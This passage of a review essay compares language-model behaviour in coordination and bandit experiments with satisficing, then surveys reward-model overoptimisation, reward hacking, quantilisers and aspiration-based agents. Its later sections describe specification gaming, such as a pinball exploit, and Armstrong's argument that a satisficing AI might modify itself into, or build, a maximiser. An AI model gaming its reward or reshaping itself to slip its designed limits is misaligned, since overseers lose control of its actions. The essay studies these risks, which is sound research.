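With no history, GPT-4o was about equally likely to choose "White" or "African". But groups of three settled on "African" 60 per cent of the time, groups of ten 72 per cent, groups of 100 98 per cent, and groups of 1,000 practically always. Luck in the first few encounters can decide which word a small group settles on, but it averages out in a large group, where a slight bias in how the model reacts to its history is enough to decide the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became fixed ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups could also reverse a model's initial preference. Llama on its own favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

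An optimiser who only wants to match her partner would favour a word only if she expected her partner to favour it, and then she would choose it from the start. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at first and developed its preference only after some encounters. An aspiration level would not explain that preference either, since a match earned the same points whichever word was used. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that once a group is large enough for every run to end with the same word, the outcome is no longer a true norm.

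A model's word preferences also affect how easily a minority can overturn a convention. In the experiments by Ashery and colleagues, the share of committed dissenters needed ranged from 2 per cent (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent. Overturning a favoured word took more dissenters than overturning a disfavoured one, and groups of Llama-3.1 abandoned their less favoured word with no dissenters. The human tipping point was between 21 and 25 per cent, but Centola and colleagues' simulated best responders also needed far fewer dissenters to make them switch when they preferred the new name. Researchers therefore can't infer a model's learning rule from its tipping point unless they first measure its preferences.

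Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the game with twelve models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Ten of them usually formed conventions. He could estimate a tipping point for seven models. It was 20 per cent for two of them and 30 per cent or more for the other five.

Some of Bin Tareaf's groups agreed from the first encounter, always on the first name in the list, which every copy had seen in the same order. Five models converged within 50 encounters, the earliest his test could detect. When he gave each copy its own order, those models took between 75 and 129 encounters. Each model still settled on the same name as before, so its copies shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its place in the list.

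Language models have probably read about the name game. Barrie and Törnberg argued in 2025 that one could not distinguish the results of Ashery and colleagues from the reproduction of memorised experiments. In *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”* (2025), Ashery and colleagues explain that they chose a well-established setting so that they could compare models with people and theory. But such a setting is also likely to be in the training data. The models' slower agreement with shuffled lists suggests that they adjust to each other, but what they have read may still help them do so.

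### Adjusting to a group

Language models do worse when they have to work out how much to adjust. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) gave models a task that people had done in 2011. Each member of a group picks a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players can't communicate or see each other's numbers. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low, or in some games exactly how far off it was. A game ends after 15 rounds if the group hasn't hit the target.

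If a group of three is 30 short, they win in the next round if everyone adds 10, but overshoot by 60 if everyone adds 30. The people in the earlier experiment corrected about 77 per cent of an error on average, while groups of language models corrected about 139 per cent. At those average rates, a group of people who are 30 short would be 7 short in the next round and then about 2 short, while a group of models would be 12 too high and then about 4 too low.

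The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, released in late 2024 and 2025. The models kept changing their numbers even when the total was close to the target. In large groups, 19 per cent of people kept the same number for a whole game when they could see the size of the error, which left the others with fewer changes to allow for. No model did this. People also needed fewer rounds as they played more games, while most of the models hardly improved.

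The models were sometimes faster, however. In small groups told only "too high" or "too low", people took 9.3 rounds on average, while DeepSeek-V3 took 6.7 when the prompt asked it to reason first. When told the exact error, people took 4.3 rounds and DeepSeek-V3 took 5.4. An ideal optimiser should never do worse with more information, provided the other players also use it well.

This task does not test satisficing directly, because a nearly right total still counts as a failure. Someone who keeps her number has not found a good enough answer, but she may be helping the group find the right one. In this respect, people came closer to good optimising than the models did.

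### Exceptions to a rule

Friedman, Harnad and Shi tested the tolerance principle on a language model in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*. They used BabyBERTa, a small model designed to learn from about as much language as a young child hears, and trained many copies from scratch on invented words. As in Shi and Emond's experiment with babies, the rule concerned word order. A regular sentence had three words followed by the same words with the first two swapped, while an exception swapped the last two. They counted a model as having learned the rule if it assigned higher probability to new sentences that followed the rule than to sentences in an order absent from its training data.

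The babies had heard 16 different sentences. BabyBERTa learned nothing when trained on 4,000 sentences four times each, even when there were no exceptions. With ten repetitions of each sentence, it learned something from 2,000 sentences. Training on 4,000 sentences ten times each worked about as well as training on 10,000 sentences four times each, although the tolerance principle counts only distinct items.

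The principle allows about 12 per cent of 4,000 sentences to be exceptions. BabyBERTa often did well with more exceptions than that, and its accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions grew. The researchers checked six sets of results for a sudden drop at the limit and found no significant one. They could have missed a small drop, because each data point came from a single trained model. But the models' success above the limit is hard to reconcile with the principle.

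The test was fairly lenient because it compared the rule with an order that never appeared in training. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers trained models on strings of 16 ones and zeros, most of which began with a one, and tested whether the models preferred a one to a zero at the start of new strings. The models learned this simpler rule from a few hundred examples. Accuracy again declined gradually, and six more tests showed no significant drop.

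A learner who had worked out the exact frequencies would have preferred a one whenever ones were in the majority. The small models therefore behaved neither like threshold learners nor like ideal optimisers. Friedman and colleagues conclude that BabyBERTa learns by a different mechanism from babies. The gap in the amount of data supports this conclusion, though the babies had already heard 14 months of speech. A closer comparison would put the examples in a trained model's prompt and ask it to complete new ones.

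### Settling before the evidence is in

Bandit problems test whether a learner tries enough options. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Gemma 2, Google's 2024 model family, a choice of ten buttons with unknown average payoffs. They prompted each model to think step by step and maximise its total reward over 50 turns. The two larger models tried only 65 per cent of the buttons on average, and the smallest tried 40 per cent. The models hardly tried any new buttons after the tenth turn.

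The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, mostly chose the best button it had tried so far. If the prompt showed the same button many times in a row, the smallest model nearly always chose that button again, even if the payoff was low.

The largest model could explain a better method than it used. When the researchers asked it to calculate the scores for UCB1, an algorithm that gives little-tried options a bonus, it identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. Yet in those cases it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and in 58 per cent it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. It could choose well among buttons it had tried but did not try new ones on its own. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB1.

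Early commitment of this kind may reflect greedy choice rather than satisficing. A greedy learner takes the best option tried so far, however poor, and needs no aspiration level. An experimenter could tell the two apart by lowering every payoff by the same amount. A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level would then try more buttons, but a greedy learner would not.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose repeatedly between two planets that might hold gold. In one version, each planet yielded gold a quarter of the time. People in an earlier experiment had divided their visits fairly evenly. At the least random setting, the models chose the same planet at least 80 per cent of the time in 90 to 97 per cent of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3 per cent of failures, and GPT-4.1 after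 9 per cent.

In this version, staying with the same planet did not reduce the reward, but the models had no information showing that. After seeing one planet fail repeatedly, an optimiser would normally try the other. A satisficer would too, unless she was content with a planet that failed three times in four. In the name game, by contrast, Llama-3.1 nearly always switched after a failure. The difference makes some sense, because a mismatch reveals what the partner chose, while an empty planet gives no information about the other one. But the two experiments used different models, so the difference may not be due to the task.

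When one planet yielded gold on 75 per cent of visits and the other on 25 per cent, the models found gold on 73 or 74 of 100 visits in their best settings, close to the 75 expected from always choosing the better planet. These scores do not show how much the models learned, because the better planet was X and the models almost always chose X first. A model that had learned nothing and stayed with its first choice would have done just as well. To measure what the models learned, the researchers would need to make Y the better planet in half the runs.

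*Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the options' names can matter too, and that two models with 8 billion parameters explored too little. Larger models explore more but can still get stuck. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen families a fixed number of queries to find the highest value in a hidden landscape. In one task, the landscape was a branching tree. Some branches looked good at first but led nowhere, and others started badly but ended at the highest values. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58 per cent of the maximum on average, compared with 94 per cent for a simple rule that chose branches partly at random. With 60 queries, the figures were 77 and 97 per cent.

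The models kept using their queries instead of stopping at a good enough value, but they searched in the wrong place, either exploring around an early find or following one branch to its end. This is closer to optimising locally than to satisficing. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that an optimal searcher in these tasks can't do better by splitting its queries across several independent searches and keeping the best result. The models did better when they split their queries this way, so they were not searching optimally.

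Models differ from each other in their commitment to a goal as much as they differ from people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a task in which people and models could abandon their current goal for a better one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each. GPT-5 persisted with its goal more than people did on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted somewhat less than people did.

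### Whether the acceptance level moves

If a model's acceptance level is optimal, it should change when the payoffs do. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of 100 points. Normally, both get nothing if the second player rejects the offer. In his variant, the second player got 40 points for rejecting it, so an optimiser should have rejected anything below 40 and accepted anything above 40.

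Each of the twelve models received offers from 10 to 50 points. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained specifically to reason, set its acceptance level correctly. It rejected more than 95 per cent of offers of 37 or less and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Some models moved their acceptance level part of the way towards the correct one, and others moved it in the wrong direction.

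Qwen3-32B had no clear level in the normal game. In the variant, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, losing a few points each time. People in ordinary ultimatum games often reject offers below about a third of the total, so Bin Tareaf thinks the model was reproducing a memorised boundary. Its behaviour fits a satisficer with an aspiration level just above 30, but that level may have come from descriptions of people rather than the model's own experience. R1-Distill's result is the best evidence of optimising among these small models, but one model is not enough to establish that training in reasoning was the cause.

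### Temperature, memory and instructions

The experimenter also controls how random a model's choices are, through a setting called the temperature. The formula is that for noisy best response, with the model's score for each word in place of s and 1 divided by the temperature in place of β. Suppose a model picks one name 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the setting Flint and colleagues used, it picks the first name 69 per cent of the time, and at 0 it picks that name every time. The same model could therefore look like a probability matcher or a maximiser, depending on the setting. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by recording the probabilities themselves, as Flint and colleagues did.

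Temperature has mattered less than this suggests. Flint and colleagues found that larger groups had stronger preferences at every temperature they tried, and temperature made little difference in the number-guessing task. Wang and colleagues found that higher temperatures rarely changed the models' basic strategy in the bandit task. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 at a temperature of 2, which chose the better planet only 65 per cent of the time and found gold on 50 visits instead of 74. Randomness is a poor substitute for exploration because it continues after the model has enough evidence.

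The experimenter also chooses the memory limits. A person forgets old encounters, but a model in the name game loses them because the researcher leaves them out of the prompt. Flint and colleagues got similar results with different memory lengths, so the groups' favourite words do not depend on a memory of exactly five encounters. In other tasks, a long history may be a problem. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that models searched better when they periodically replaced the full record with a summary.

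Changes to the instructions can have much larger effects. In Bin Tareaf's standard version of the name game, Llama-3.1-8B never formed a convention, but it always did when he described its character as self-interested. Phi-3 formed one in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described its character, and in none when a table gave the same description. Results that depend on such details are weak evidence of any general way of learning.

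Prompts can also tell the model to optimise. Ashery and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points given what the other player did, which is close to a definition of best response. A model that then behaves like an optimiser may only be following instructions. But such instructions do not guarantee optimisation, since the models in the bandit and search tasks failed to maximise even though their prompts told them to.

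Training can change behaviour that prompting changes little. Prompts advising the models to develop a consistent role and adapt to the group did not reliably help them in the number-guessing task. Maini and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for keeping its previous number if it gave a coherent reason. The chance that it kept its number rose from almost zero to nearly 100 per cent. Groups often solved the most games with versions from partway through training, which sometimes kept their numbers and sometimes changed them.

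## AI systems designed to stop at good enough

The language models in these experiments settled early although nobody had asked them to. Engineers have also designed systems to stop at good enough, and have done so for decades to save computing time. AI safety researchers have proposed the same approach as a way to prevent harm.

### Any valid plan or the best one

In automated planning, a program is given a list of possible actions and looks for a sequence of them that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The International Planning Competition first separated optimal planners from satisficing ones at its fourth contest, in 2004. According to *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011), an overview of that contest, an optimal planner must prove a guarantee about the quality of its plan, while a satisficing planner has to guarantee only that its plan is correct.

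In a standard test problem called Gripper, a robot with two hands carries balls from one room to another. It can move 20 balls one at a time in 79 actions, or two at a time in 59. Both plans are valid, so a satisficing planner can stop at either. An optimal planner must also rule out every plan shorter than 59 actions. The overview cites proofs by Malte Helmert that, for most of the contest's problem types, the time needed to find some plan grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, while finding the best plan is NP-complete. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

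*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) reports results for eight types of problem. LAMA, a satisficing planner, solved 558 of 720 problems (about 78 per cent). Two optimal planners, SymK and Scorpion, solved 154 and 140 of 240 (64 and 58 per cent). These percentages are not directly comparable, because the two kinds of planner were given different problems. SymK solved all 30 of its Gripper problems while LAMA failed on 25 of its 90, which suggests that LAMA's were harder. The contrast is clearer in Barman, in which a robot mixes drinks. LAMA solved 49 of 90 problems, SymK 12 of 30 and Scorpion none. On 20 Barman problems from the optimal track of the 2011 contest, the eight planners in *Lifted Sequential Planning with Lazy Constraint Generation Solvers* (2023) each solved between 0 and 12.

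To measure what satisficing planners lose in quality, researchers often divide the length of the best known plan by the length of the planner's own. The 79-action plan for Gripper scores 0.75. *SibylSat* (2024) uses this score for three planners on 948 problems that come with instructions for breaking tasks into parts. The SibylSat planner solved 706 of them, and its first plans averaged 0.98. The other two solved fewer and averaged 0.89 and 0.91. These scores compare each plan with the shortest that any of the three planners found, which may not be the shortest possible. Quality can be much lower. *On-line Planning and Scheduling* (2014) reports that in one satisficing track of the 2008 contest, where actions took time and could overlap, most planners solved many problems but scored badly because their plans were poor.

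That track rewarded plan quality, and some planners keep improving a plan after finding it. In this field, "satisficing" therefore often means only that a planner doesn't prove its plan is the best. A planner that stops at the first valid plan satisfices in Simon's sense, with validity as its aspiration level.

### When a higher score means a worse result

A planning program can check exactly whether a plan reaches the goal, but the developers of a language model have only an imperfect measure of what they want. They often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

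Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell.

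Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and let d be its square root. For best-of-n sampling, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gain in true score fitted this formula, where α and β depend on the reward model:

d × (α − β × d)

If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at about 150 answers and disappear by 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the decline. A penalty on K during reinforcement learning worked much like early stopping, since it ended the process sooner without improving the true score at any given K.

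Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons between answers, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to:

√min(K, ln M)

Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation can't add much, and the developers risk exploiting errors in the reward model. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by only 41 per cent. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. It explains why the gain levels off, but a limit on the gain does not by itself imply that the true score will fall.

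Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for a broad class of methods including best-of-n, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, so it can fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small worked example. Selecting from more and more answers under one imperfect measure raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 before it drops towards 0.10, while under another measure the true reward falls immediately.

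Khalaf and colleagues recommend choosing at random among the answers, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen, so that one overestimated score can't decide the outcome. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, choosing from 75 candidate actions at a time, and found that it helped only modestly.

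These results are good evidence against maximising an imperfect score. But as with early stopping, a developer who stopped where the true reward peaked would still be optimising. If she doesn't know where the peak is, she has to guess how much is enough.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a design that limits the damage without requiring anyone to know where the peak is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a maximiser told to make money on the stock market, with nothing in its goal to stop it from causing a crash. Her alternative, the quantiliser, works like this:

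1. Start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people take in the same task.
2. Rank the actions by the imperfect score.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its original probability.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely actions, with scores from 1 to 100, and q is 0.1. The quantiliser picks one of the ten best at random, so each has a probability of 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Its average score is 95.5, compared with 50.5 for the trusted distribution and 100 for a maximiser.

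Suppose that one of the 100 actions does 1,000 euros of damage that the score leaves out. An action drawn from the trusted distribution does 10 euros of damage on average. The quantiliser does 100 euros of damage on average if the harmful action is among the top ten, and none otherwise. A maximiser does the full 1,000 if the harmful action has the highest score. In general, a quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so expected harm is at most 1/q times as high.

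A commenter in *explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-n sampling as simpler and almost as good. Best-of-ten also makes no action more than ten times as likely, so it has the same limit on harm, but its average score in this example is only about 91.4. No method has a higher expected score than a quantiliser under the same limit on how much likelier any action may become.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the conditions for this guarantee. The guarantee holds if actions can be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. Suppose the harmful action is in the top ten, and another of the 100 actions, outside the top ten, has a hidden benefit of 1,000 euros. The hidden effects cancel out across the trusted distribution, but the quantiliser loses 100 euros on average, so the limit fails.

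Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. In a pinball game, a maximiser could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as cheating. The quantilisers achieved better true results than the maximisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in a task with a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. Carey's quantilisers were networks trained to imitate the best recorded games, and a q of 0.1 left only 38 of the 380 recordings to learn from. The research organisation Forethought, replying to a reader of its newsletter, still describes how to train a quantiliser as an open problem.

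Quantilising is harder to do safely on long tasks. If a system quantilises each of ten successive choices with q at 0.1, a harmful sequence could become up to ten billion times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the task.

### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a project called SatisfIA, which designs agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe a version for several measures at once. With a single measure, the agent works step by step:

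1. For each situation and action, calculate the lowest and highest total the agent could expect from then on.
2. Give each action its own target, as close to the current target as that action allows.
3. Pick one action with a target at or below the current one and another with a target at or above it. Choose between them at random, so that their targets average out to the current one.
4. After seeing the result, put the new target at the same relative position in the new range, and repeat.

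SatisfIA's *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* gives the example of an agent going to a market to buy one or two packs of three apples. If it walks, it always arrives in time, so it can expect between three and six apples. If it takes public transport, it arrives in time only two times in three, so it can expect between two and four. Suppose its target is three. If the agent walks, it buys one pack. If it takes public transport, three is halfway between the two and four it could expect, so on arrival it sets a new target halfway between three and six and buys one or two packs with equal probability. Both plans average three apples, but public transport leaves the agent with none a third of the time.

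If the agent's predictions about the world are correct and the target is achievable, the expected total provably meets it. The target can also be a range, or a combination such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each.

An agent can meet a target on average and still be unsafe. In SatisfIA's example, an agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could do so on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. But there are usually many plans that meet a target, so designers can add safety criteria for choosing among them, such as staying close to a default way of acting. Finding good criteria is difficult. SatisfIA tested two simple rules meant to prevent extreme behaviour in an agent that needed 14 apples within a week and could pick up to six a day. With one rule, the agent picked the maximum on each of the first two days, and with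 the other it picked none for four days and had to pick the maximum on each of the last two.

The guarantee also requires a correct model of the world, which designers can supply for a small simulation but not for a real economy or climate.

### Thresholds for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method for steering a language model while it writes. It maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a threshold. For each token, the method does the following:

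1. Take ten candidates for the next token from the model.
2. Estimate how each reward model would score the finished answer if it continued with that token.
3. Give each secondary reward a weight according to its threshold, or no weight if the answer already meets it.
4. Make tokens with a higher weighted total more likely, and pick one.

The researchers set the harmlessness threshold at −12, on a scale from −36 to 0, because GPT-4 rated over 90 per cent of answers above that level harmless. As judged by GPT-4, SITAlign beat a method that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards by 22.3 per cent on helpfulness. The other method did better on harmlessness, so the result reflects a different trade-off rather than an improvement on both measures.

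The threshold also applies to the average score, so it would be met if half the answers scored −2 and half scored −22. Using an average may be acceptable for humour, another of the rewards tested, but it is a weak safeguard against dangerous answers.

Once harmlessness meets its threshold, SITAlign stops pushing that score up, but it keeps maximising helpfulness, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This is optimisation under constraints, like looking for the largest flat with a rent of at most 1,200 euros, where no size is large enough to end the search. The researchers leave open whether this approach reduces overoptimisation.

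### Whether a satisficer would turn into a maximiser

In 2011, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficing system could be as dangerous as a maximiser if it could modify itself. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a certain level. If the level is nine paperclips, a plan with a 90 per cent chance of making ten is enough. A paperclip maximiser's expected output would be at least as high as the satisficer's, so the satisficer could also reach the level by turning itself into a maximiser or building one, and this may be the easiest way.

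A reader gave the example of a game show where a contestant who loses a coin toss gets eight paperclips, and one who wins is offered nine but can refuse them to get ten. A satisficer with a level of nine would accept the nine, so its expected total before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten, so its expected total is nine. The satisficer can therefore raise its expected total to nine only by becoming a maximiser or by committing in advance to refuse the first offer, which is what a maximiser would do anyway.

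The indicator function treats all results of nine or more paperclips as equally good, which creates a different problem. The agent has no use for a tenth paperclip, but it still maximises its chance of having at least nine. It might keep using resources to recount them, to raise that chance from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

Armstrong shows that a satisficer can find it acceptable to become a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than his title suggests. A satisficer that already expects to reach its aspiration level has no reason to change. If several plans are good enough, what it does also depends on its rule for choosing among them.

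A quantiliser ranks possible actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q, with both the fraction and the odds set by a trusted distribution, such as the actions people would take. If people given the same task would build a maximiser one time in a million, a quantiliser with q set to 0.1 would do so at most one time in 100,000. But this offers little protection if people often solve such tasks by writing a program that optimises something.

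An aspiration-based agent's target has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If the target is eight to eleven paperclips, making as many as possible would overshoot it. The agent also does not need to keep making success more certain, because any plan with an expected total in that range is good enough. It could still meet its target by getting another system to maximise something else, but the SatisfIA project treats that possibility as out of scope.

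SITAlign does not answer the objection, because it explicitly maximises its main reward. It chooses among ten candidate tokens at a time and incurs a penalty for straying from the original model, which limits how far it can push that reward. But if it wrote a program and someone ran it, the thresholds would restrain the program only if one of the reward models had detected the danger in the text.
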